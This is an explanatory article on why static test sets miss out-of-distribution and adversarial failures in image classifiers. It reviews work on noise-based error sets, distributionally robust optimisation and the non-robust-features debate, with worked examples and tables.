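# Out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial perturbations as failures that static benchmarks miss

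## What a fixed test set measures and what it leaves out

Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a program that reads handwritten digits, for example, researchers collect thousands of images, record the right answer for each, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the recorded ones. The resulting program is called a model, and a model that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier. Researchers judge a model by running it on examples not used in the fitting and counting the correct answers.

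A model can score very well on a fixed test set and still fail in use. It may receive out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source unlike the one that supplied the training and test examples. Someone may also search for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that makes the model err. An ordinary test gives little warning of either failure.

### Test sets and the i.i.d. assumption

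Researchers fit a model on a training set and judge it on a separate test set. A benchmark turns this split into a public contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split in two, a metric, and a leaderboard that ranks the models. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to name the digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of test images labelled correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard MNIST as solved. The United States defence research agency DARPA made this kind of testing the norm in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised machine vision and translation within a few years and fallen far short. A benchmark is static when it tests many models on the same fixed items and reports an average score.

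The score matters for what it allows people to infer about inputs outside the test. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, f(x) for the model's answer, and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. On n test items the average is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the empirical error. It estimates the expected error, the average loss over an unlimited supply of new items from the same source. Statisticians call such a source a distribution, and it fixes how often each combination of input and label occurs. P denotes the original distribution.

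The estimate is sound under three conditions. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out contamination, where test items appear in the training data. There must be enough items, and they must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and no item carries information about another. For example, a hundred digits written by one person give a less reliable estimate than a hundred digits written by a hundred people.

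In machine learning, the i.i.d. assumption usually means that both training and test items come independently from the same distribution P. Developers often arrange this by shuffling a single collection and splitting it in two. The score is then a fair estimate of performance on P, but a narrow one, because both halves share the collection's peculiarities. If every photograph comes from a sunny country, for example, no test item will show snow.

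### Three kinds of loss

Let Q be some other distribution, for instance the one that supplies a model's inputs a year after its release. Let δ be a change to an input, and let ε be the perturbation budget, the largest change an adversary may make. A single model then has three different expected losses:

- Loss on P: E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P.
- Loss on Q: E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from Q.
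- Adversarial loss: E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], where (x, y) comes from P and the maximum runs over every δ of size at most ε.

E stands for the average over the distribution. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres on the adversarial version. The item still comes from P, but an adversary then alters it in whatever permitted way hurts the model most, while the correct label stays the same.

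*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) points out that adversarial loss equals ordinary loss on P when the perturbation budget is zero. A larger budget can only raise adversarial loss or leave it the same, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged. Loss on Q can be higher or lower than loss on P, since a shift towards easier inputs lowers it. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) rewrites adversarial loss as the worst loss over a set of shifted distributions, which is relevant to whether the two failures are the same.

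The three quantities also differ in how hard they are to measure. Expected loss under P or Q can be estimated by averaging over a sample of labelled items, though labelled items from a future Q are often unavailable. Measuring adversarial loss requires a search for the worst δ around every item, and no practical search is guaranteed to find it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explained in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an average over a random test set is therefore an unbiased estimate of expected loss, whereas a score against any particular attack understates the adversarial loss. One defence for classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, but a stronger search by Uesato and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0%.

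### Norms and budgets

A norm measures the size of a change, so that we can say the change is "at most ε". An image is a list of pixel values, so δ is a list of changes, one per pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes, ignoring their signs.

The choice of norm determines which changes an adversary can make. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Changing every pixel by 8 gives an ℓ2 size of 8 × √784 = 224, the same as changing one pixel by 224. In the ℓ∞ norm, the sizes are 8 and 224, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows the faint change across the whole image but not the conspicuous change to one pixel.

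The number given for a budget also depends on the pixel scale, so a robustness score cannot be interpreted without its scale as well as its norm and budget. Uesato and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets of 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 2 for ImageNet, both on a scale from 0 to 255. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) uses a budget of 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which equals 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

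Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel, as a rough stand-in for how similar two images look to people, and they left better measures to future research. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change some pixels by almost the full range, though few viewers would notice. Conversely, a high limit on the norm may let the adversary turn a 3 into a real 8. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that such a change should not count as adversarial, since the true label has changed too.

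### How distributions shift

A shift from P to Q can change different parts of the relation between inputs and labels. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) classify shifts by cause and define each type by which part changes.

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then have to recognise them in paintings.

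Label frequencies can change as well. Suppose a model trained on data from winter patients uses symptoms to distinguish influenza from the common cold. In summer, influenza produces the same symptoms but is much rarer. If the model tends to predict influenza in doubtful cases, it will get more of those cases wrong.

A spurious correlation can also stop holding. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water and nearly all the landbirds against land, a classifier may rely on the background, which is a spurious feature, and neglect the bird, which is the core feature. It then labels a duck in a field as a landbird. Liu and colleagues observe that one can describe this shift as a change in the proportions of groups, in which ducks in fields, rare in training, become common in use. The kinds of shift therefore overlap.

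Shifts differ in origin too. A natural shift comes about through the way people collect data, as when new photographers, places or dates enter. A corruption is a synthetic change that takes no account of the model, such as noise, blur or fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet photographs and named the result ImageNet-C. Their measure averages over the corruptions, and they set it against adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst change that someone has tailored to the classifier. (As they write the formula, the adversary picks one change for all images. In the definition of Mądry and colleagues the adversary picks a new change for each image, which is the harsher test.)

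Because a corruption doesn't depend on the model, a set of corrupted images is a sample from another distribution, Q. ImageNet-C is itself a static benchmark, for a different distribution from the original. Between AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and ResNet-50, from 2015, the error rate on clean photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in how much the corruptions added to the error. Both networks are long out of date, but they show that loss on P can fall substantially while the gap in loss between P and Q barely changes.

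### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a model answers all n test items correctly. If its true error rate on P is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%, so the upper limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has shown. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is approximately 3/n, an approximation that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples larger than 30.

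If a model answers 10,000 independent test items without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 0.03%. A model with that error rate and a million inputs a day would make about 300 errors a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million independent items, all answered correctly.

A perfect score on 10,000 items drawn from the test distribution P limits how often P produces inputs the model gets wrong, but not how often a different distribution Q does. If those inputs are a thousand times as common under Q, an error rate of 0.03% under P becomes 30% under Q.

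An adversary can cause errors without any change in the frequencies. With the right-or-wrong loss, adversarial loss is the probability that an item drawn from P has an error within distance ε, and a test set doesn't measure how far each item is from the nearest error. Testing on more items from P would shrink the 0.03%, but it still wouldn't measure the new frequencies or these distances.

### An invented example

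In a made-up example, a machine sorts lemons from limes by a colour reading from 0 (green) to 100 (yellow) and labels a fruit a lemon when the reading is 50 or more. P is the main harvest, and Q is an early harvest with many unripe lemons. The adversary is a person with a coloured lamp who can shift any reading by up to 6 points without changing the fruit's true label.

| Fruit | Reading | Share in P | Share in Q | Correct without lamp | Correct whatever the lamp does |
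|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark limes | 20 | 40% | 40% | yes | yes |
| Pale limes | 45 | 10% | 10% | yes | no |
| Pale lemons | 55 | 10% | 10% | yes | no |
| Ripe lemons | 80 | 39% | 10% | yes | yes |
| Unripe lemons | 40 | 1% | 30% | no | no |

The machine errs only on unripe lemons in the main harvest, so its accuracy there is 99%. With the same rule, it scores 70% on the early harvest. When the lamp is used against it on the main harvest, it scores 79%, because the pale fruit of both kinds have readings within 6 points of the cut-off. If the lamp could move readings by only 4 points, accuracy would return to 99%.

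A test set of 100 fruit from the main harvest would contain no unripe lemon about 37% of the time, and the machine would then score 100%. On a huge test set from that harvest, the machine would score 99%, but the test would still not measure either of the lower figures.

If the owner refits the rule on early fruit, so that readings from 38 to 42 also count as lemon, accuracy rises to 100% on both harvests but stays at 79% against the lamp. Shielding the sensor from stray light would block the lamp's effect but leave the original rule at 70% on the early harvest.

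The two failures are easy to tell apart in this example because different fruit cause them. With other invented numbers, the same fruit could cause both. For real models, we need evidence to determine whether out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial perturbations expose the same weakness, whether the two failures have the same cause, and whether a remedy for one also works on the other.

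## The view that both failures are one kind of error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two failures are linked in real image classifiers, so a network that errs on noisy images should also have errors very close to the clean ones. Their argument concerns the error set, which is all the inputs a model gets wrong. The error rate on noisy images depends on how many of them fall inside that set, while adversarial robustness depends on the distance from a clean image to the set's nearest point. Both measures describe the same set, so anyone who knows its shape can calculate one from the other.

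### When the boundary is flat

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation σ sets the typical size of these numbers. Let x₀ be a clean image that the model labels correctly, and let μ be the share of its noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the matching t. About 1% of draws fall below −2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

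Suppose the model is linear. The boundary between its right and wrong answers is then flat, and its error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of that boundary. Let d be the shortest distance from x₀ to the boundary. Noise that pushes the image sideways, parallel to the boundary, brings it no closer to an error, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The model errs when it exceeds d, so

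μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues take the case of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean image. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, n, but a typical noisy copy lies σ√n from the clean image. With three dimensions that is about 0.17, which is closer than the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

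This explains why networks that tolerate strong random noise fail after a tiny, deliberately chosen change, a contrast that had puzzled researchers. In many dimensions, nearly all of a random change runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect, whereas an adversary can make the whole change point straight at the boundary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) reviews proofs that, even when the boundary is slightly curved, the random noise needed to fool a classifier in D dimensions is about √D times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation.

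Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take this to mean that better adversarial robustness improves robustness to noise, and they mention the opposite reading, that weakness to noise causes adversarial examples. The formula supports neither causal claim, because it relates two measurements of the same boundary, and moving the boundary changes both.

### Do real networks fit the formula?

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula holds for five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images. Of these, one was trained normally, one on images with added Gaussian noise, and one on inputs perturbed to raise the model's current loss (adversarial training). The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one trained with noise and one without.

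For each test image, they found the σ at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would lie at 2.33σ. Most of the measurements were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted.

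The plotted points were medians over groups of 50 images, and single images can deviate considerably from the formula. With noise of σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one reasonably close to the prediction, at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, the network would misclassify about 38% of the noisy copies.

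### A bound that holds for any model

Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not assume a flat boundary. The oldest isoperimetric inequality is that a circular plot of land needs the shortest fence of all plots with the same area. The Gaussian version applies to sets that contain the same share μ of the noise. If each set is enlarged to include every point within some distance r, a half-space gains the smallest additional share.

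To derive the bound, suppose μ is below one half and take a half-space that contains a share μ of the noisy copies. Its edge lies −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean image. Enlarging the half-space by that distance moves its edge to the clean image, which is the centre of the noise, so it then contains half of the noisy copies. An error set of any other shape with the same share μ grows at least as fast, so enlarging it by the same distance makes it contain at least half. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

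The proof uses only the error rate and the Gaussian distribution of the noise, so the result holds for any model, regardless of the network's design, its training or the curvature of its boundary. Even for strong noise with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before a typical noisy copy of an image could be at a distance of more than 5 from its nearest error.

But the bound applies to distances from noisy images, and an adversary usually starts from a clean one. Suppose a model on 3,072 dimensions errs on all inputs more than 5.71 from the clean image x₀ and on no others. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are that far from x₀, so the error rate is again 1%. A typical noisy copy is less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. No theorem rules out such a model. Ford and colleagues proved their bound for noisy images, and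 for clean images they have a formula that fits the networks they measured.

They also tested how close networks come to the theorem's limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running PGD from them. In all five networks, the distances to the nearest error were already close to the maximum the theorem allows. A network near that limit can become more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had improved mostly in this way, tolerating stronger noise before its error rate reached 1%.

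### Training against one failure and testing on the other

If the two failures share an error set, training that pushes errors away from clean images should help with noise, and training on noise should help against adversarial perturbations. Ford and colleagues found both effects. Noise training moderately improved robustness to small adversarial perturbations, though adversarial training improved it more. They then tested the CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of corruption from the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of them, averaged over five severity levels.

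| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training greatly improved performance on the noise corruptions, although the network had never trained on random noise. This is the study's best evidence that the link holds beyond the formula. The gain in the average is less impressive, because it comes largely from the noise corruptions and glass blur. Across all 15 corruptions, the adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one on eight and worse on seven. Training with stronger noise (σ up to 0.4) lowered the average to 74.7%, below that of ordinary training.

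Training on noisy images did not eliminate errors on them. A CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images, while an ordinary network scored about 95% on clean test images. By the half-space formula, an error rate this high implies that the noise-trained network still has adversarial examples.

Failed defences provide another kind of evidence. Researchers had proposed protecting ImageNet classifiers by processing images first, for example by compressing them, reducing their colour depth, removing noise, or randomly resizing and padding them. Later attacks broke these defences, which had deprived the standard search for adversarial images of a usable gradient, the signal that guides each step, without removing the errors. Ford and colleagues tested the defences on images with Gaussian noise and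 found no improvement. They proposed this test as a quick check on new defences, since counting errors on noisy images is much easier than searching for the nearest error.

### Where the link fails

The check would have rejected at least one defence that worked. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations, but Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate than an ordinary network on noisy images. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, it was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

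Earlier researchers had found that this network resists an adversary by applying a threshold to the pixels, treating each as either dark or bright. A change too small to carry a pixel across the threshold therefore has no effect. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it can carry some pixels across. If the threshold lay at half brightness, noise of σ = 0.3 would do this to about 5% of fully dark pixels. The network's error set is therefore far from a half-space, and the formula no longer connects the two failures. Thresholding may work only on MNIST images, since they are almost black and white already, but the example still shows that a model can become more robust to an adversary and less robust to noise.

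Results on fog and contrast also limit the thesis. At the highest severity, fog reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 76.6% accuracy, the adversarially trained one to 44.2% and the one trained on mild noise to 38.0%. With reduced contrast, the accuracies were 85.7%, 55.3% and 19.4%, respectively. Noise training also cut Inception v3's accuracy in the severest fog from 51.0% to 39.6%. This may be because fog, unlike noise, alters the broad gradations of light in an image more than its fine detail. Adversarial and noise training moved errors away from clean images in most directions but increased them in the directions that fog and low contrast take.

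The file format also affected accuracy. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained Inception v3 scored 57% when Ford and colleagues added the noise themselves, but only 10% on the published version of the benchmark, whose images had been JPEG-compressed. People can barely see the difference between the two sets of images. Nobody had searched for a change that would fool this network, and it had been trained on this kind of noise.

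The results support a narrower claim than Ford and colleagues' thesis that adversarial robustness and robustness to "more general and realistic image corruptions" should improve together. For networks with nearly flat boundaries, errors in random noise and errors close to clean images are related. The evidence does not establish this for every corruption, and the study did not test natural shifts. Its networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the measured fit describes image classifiers of that period.

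Even when the boundary is flat, random and adversarial perturbations can add different amounts of loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a category, with inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. As the number of dimensions grows, the loss added by random perturbations shrinks to zero, while the loss added by an adversary does not. This agrees with the half-space geometry, where a random change of fixed length spreads over more directions as the dimension grows, so less of it points in the one direction that alters the prediction. In the example with σ = 0.1, the noise stays equally damaging in high dimensions only because its total length grows with √n. Guarding against random changes of the same length as the adversary's therefore gives little protection against the adversary.

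*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a rival geometric explanation of why errors lie so close. It estimates the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, whereas photographs of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. A set that extends in almost every dimension passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust to adversaries, but even the most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions.

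This is a correlation, backed by a derivation for a simplified ellipsoid, and it concerns only adversarial robustness. The explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the size of the regions that networks assign to each class, and would make errors in noise another effect of that size. It does not refute the half-space account, since a large region of wrong answers could produce errors in noise too. Salvatore and colleagues group Ford and colleagues' argument with other explanations based on high dimensionality, and report that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

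### Adversarial loss as a distribution shift

A second, purely mathematical argument that both failures are one kind of error comes from distributionally robust optimisation, the study of how to find the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In machine learning, the set often contains every distribution within a given distance of the original distribution P.

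Wasserstein distances measure how far one must move the contents of one distribution to turn it into another. The ordinary kind counts the average movement. The Wasserstein-∞ distance counts the longest single movement. A Wasserstein-∞ ball of radius ε around P therefore contains every distribution that one can make by moving each input at most ε. If labels may not change, then

max E[ℓ(f(x), y)] over all Q in the ball = E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)] over all δ of size at most ε,

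where (x, y) comes from Q on the left and from P on the right. The right-hand side is the adversarial loss.

Moving every input to the worst point within ε of it gives a distribution in the ball whose expected loss is exactly the adversarial loss, so the left side is at least as large as the right. In any other distribution in the ball, each input came from an original input no more than ε away, so its loss cannot exceed the worst loss within ε of that original. Averaging over all inputs shows that the left side is also no larger than the right, so the two are equal. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a proof along these lines, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the result for classifiers. Kuhn and colleagues credit the discovery to Gao and colleagues in 2017 and prove a general version under mild technical conditions.

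So an adversarial attack is literally a distribution shift. This is true of every model, including one that ignores its input and one that has learned exactly the right features, so it can't explain why a particular model fails, and it doesn't show that adversarial and natural failures have a common cause. An explanation would have to identify something in the model or its training data, such as a reliance on superficial statistics (surface patterns that happen to accompany the labels).

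The worst distribution also depends on the model. In the lemon example, the lamp does the most harm by pushing pale fruit across the cut-off at 50, so moving the cut-off would change the worst use of the lamp. The early harvest, however, is the same whatever rule the machine uses.

Most natural shifts lie outside the ball. Turning the main harvest into the early one without changing any labels would require some ripe lemons with a reading of 80 to become unripe ones with a reading of 40, but the lamp can change a reading by at most 6. Likewise, altering each pixel of the old photographs by at most 8 out of 255 would not produce photographs from a new city. If the frequency of a label changes, as that of influenza does in summer, no radius is large enough, because movement within the ball doesn't change any labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the norms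 that researchers use for adversarial perturbations and the changes that occur naturally.

One could instead limit the average movement across inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, identify this as the difference between adversarial training, which limits the change to each input, and ordinary Wasserstein methods, which let some inputs move far if others stay put. In the fruit example, an average movement of 11.6 points is enough to reach the early harvest, where the machine scores 70%. But the same limit also allows distributions in which dark limes and ripe lemons move across the cut-off, and the machine scores only about 44% on these. An owner who prepared for the worst of them would mainly be preparing for harvests that no orchard produces.

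## The view that both come from features that hold only in the test data

The shape of an error set describes where a model fails, and a second view looks to the data to explain why training left those errors. A model can lower its training loss by using any property of the input that helps predict the label, whether or not a person would think it relevant. The test items share the peculiarities of the training data, so using these properties also raises the test score. The model then fails on inputs from a source where the correlation between property and label is absent, or when an adversary reverses it.

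Researchers call such properties shortcuts. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur cite *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, among the work showing that networks find superficial ways to predict the label. Their standard example is similar to the waterbirds. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so accuracy drops when the backgrounds are swapped.

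That example concerns distribution shift. The best-known evidence that adversarial perturbations work in a similar way comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

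E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if this remains true after an adversary has made the most harmful permitted change δ to each input:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this stricter condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

A made-up case with two readings, x₁ and x₂, shows how a non-robust feature can dominate. In one class x₁ averages 0.1 and x₂ averages 1, and in the other they average −0.1 and −1. The readings are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The most accurate rule weights each reading by its average divided by its variance, which gives 250x₁ + 4x₂, and picks the class by the sign of the result. It misclassifies fewer than one item in ten million. But a typical item of the positive class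 scores 29, of which x₁ contributes 25, so lowering x₁ by 0.12 reverses the answer. A rule based on x₂ alone would withstand any change smaller than 1 on a typical item, but it would misclassify 2.3% of ordinary items.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for classes with bell-curve distributions like these, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the spread of the data. A change of 0.1 is large relative to the spread of x₁ and small relative to the spread of x₂, but both changes are the same size under the adversary's norm.

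### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such features could teach the right answers. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the true class. Under such a rule, every cat might become a deer.
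3. They searched for a small perturbation that made the classifier assign the image to the target class.
4. They relabelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new classifier on this set alone, in the ordinary way.
6. They tested the new classifier on the original test images, unperturbed and with their true labels.

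The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, changes each one by about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. They repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, a smaller task made from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
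| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives stronger evidence, although its scores are lower. In that training set, every picture labelled "deer" looks like a cat to a person. A classifier that had learned from the visible content would label a clean picture of a cat "deer" and score close to zero. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the perturbations had added, which also occur in unperturbed pictures of the labelled class.

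In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, made a substitute that produced nearly the same activity in the network's last layer before the output. They started each substitute from an unrelated image, so that features the robust network did not use would no longer correlate with the label. Ordinary training on these substitutes produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and adversarially perturbed images. The same training on substitutes built from an ordinary network produced a classifier that was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness, so the difference in robustness came from the data.

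### Leakage and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that some of the accuracy in the random-target version came from robust features after all. A small perturbation can push a robust feature slightly towards the target class, though it can't reverse the feature. With random targets, the visible content provides no stronger signal against that push, so a new classifier can learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target set using only ten features that he could prove to be robust, and it scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images. (He compares this with 88%, but that number matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) On the fixed-rule set the same method scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage does not explain that result.

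*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that the outcome depends on how one searches for the perturbation. Nakkiran attacked one network while requiring that ten others, trained separately on the same task, still give the right answer. The resulting images fooled the first network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a freshly trained one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the label of the next class in the list.

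| Perturbation | Fools a fresh network | New classifier gives true label | New classifier gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's search, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary search, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's search, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new classifier learned from the visible content and labeled cats as deer. These perturbations evidently contain nothing that helps classify real images, and exploit accidental properties of one trained network. Even with the ordinary search, his ℓ∞ version produced a classifier whose predictions matched the visible content more often than the hidden patterns. A new network can therefore learn non-robust features, but does not always rely on them more than on the visible content.

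He also built a task with no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 such images until it had fitted almost all the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on nearly every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the fragility came from overfitting.

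Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a model without any would still use non-robust features if they predicted the label. They added that Nakkiran's result fits their explanation of why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Perturbations transfer when they alter useful features that the networks share, and Nakkiran's neither altered such features nor transferred. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one set of weights.

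### A special case of superficial statistics?

In another *Distill* comment, Justin Gilmer, who co-wrote the study of errors in noise, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the ImageNet-C paper, argued that Ilyas and colleagues had rediscovered a special case of a principle known from work on distribution shift. The principle is that models rely on superficial statistics, which are useful on i.i.d. test items even when people neither use nor notice them. An adversarial perturbation is a worst-case shift in those statistics, so one should expect it to cause errors.

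Their main evidence did not involve adversarial perturbations. The low frequencies of an image are its broad gradations of light, and the high frequencies are its abrupt changes from pixel to pixel. An extreme high-pass filter removes nearly everything except the high frequencies and leaves pictures that look plain grey to people. Models trained and tested on such pictures reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The filtered images still contain patterns, which become visible when the images are rescaled.

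Gilmer and Hendrycks added that adversarial training makes a model swap some superficial statistics for others, as its poor results on foggy images suggest. They wanted researchers to stop concentrating on tiny perturbations and to build harder, more varied test sets. Later work found that adversarial training can even increase a model's reliance on backgrounds.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed with most of this. They welcomed the high-frequency result as another example of models learning from patterns that mean nothing to people, and accepted that models should withstand much more than norm-limited perturbations. But they objected to the suggestion that everyone already knew models learn this way. They replied that most researchers had treated weakness to noise as a defect that would disappear as models improved, and few had traced it to useful features.

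The two sides shared an assumption that neither experiment tested. Both the relabelled classifier and the high-pass models were scored on test images from the original source. These scores establish that patterns invisible to people predict the label there. Whether the same patterns stop predicting it in photographs from a new city is a separate matter. A feature can be spurious without being non-robust, or non-robust without being spurious, as some invented features of bird photographs illustrate:

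| Feature | Predicts the label in photographs from a new source | Survives a small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the bird | yes | yes |
| Water behind the bird | no | yes |
| Fine texture of the feathers | yes | no |
| Faint sensor pattern of one photographer's camera | no | no |

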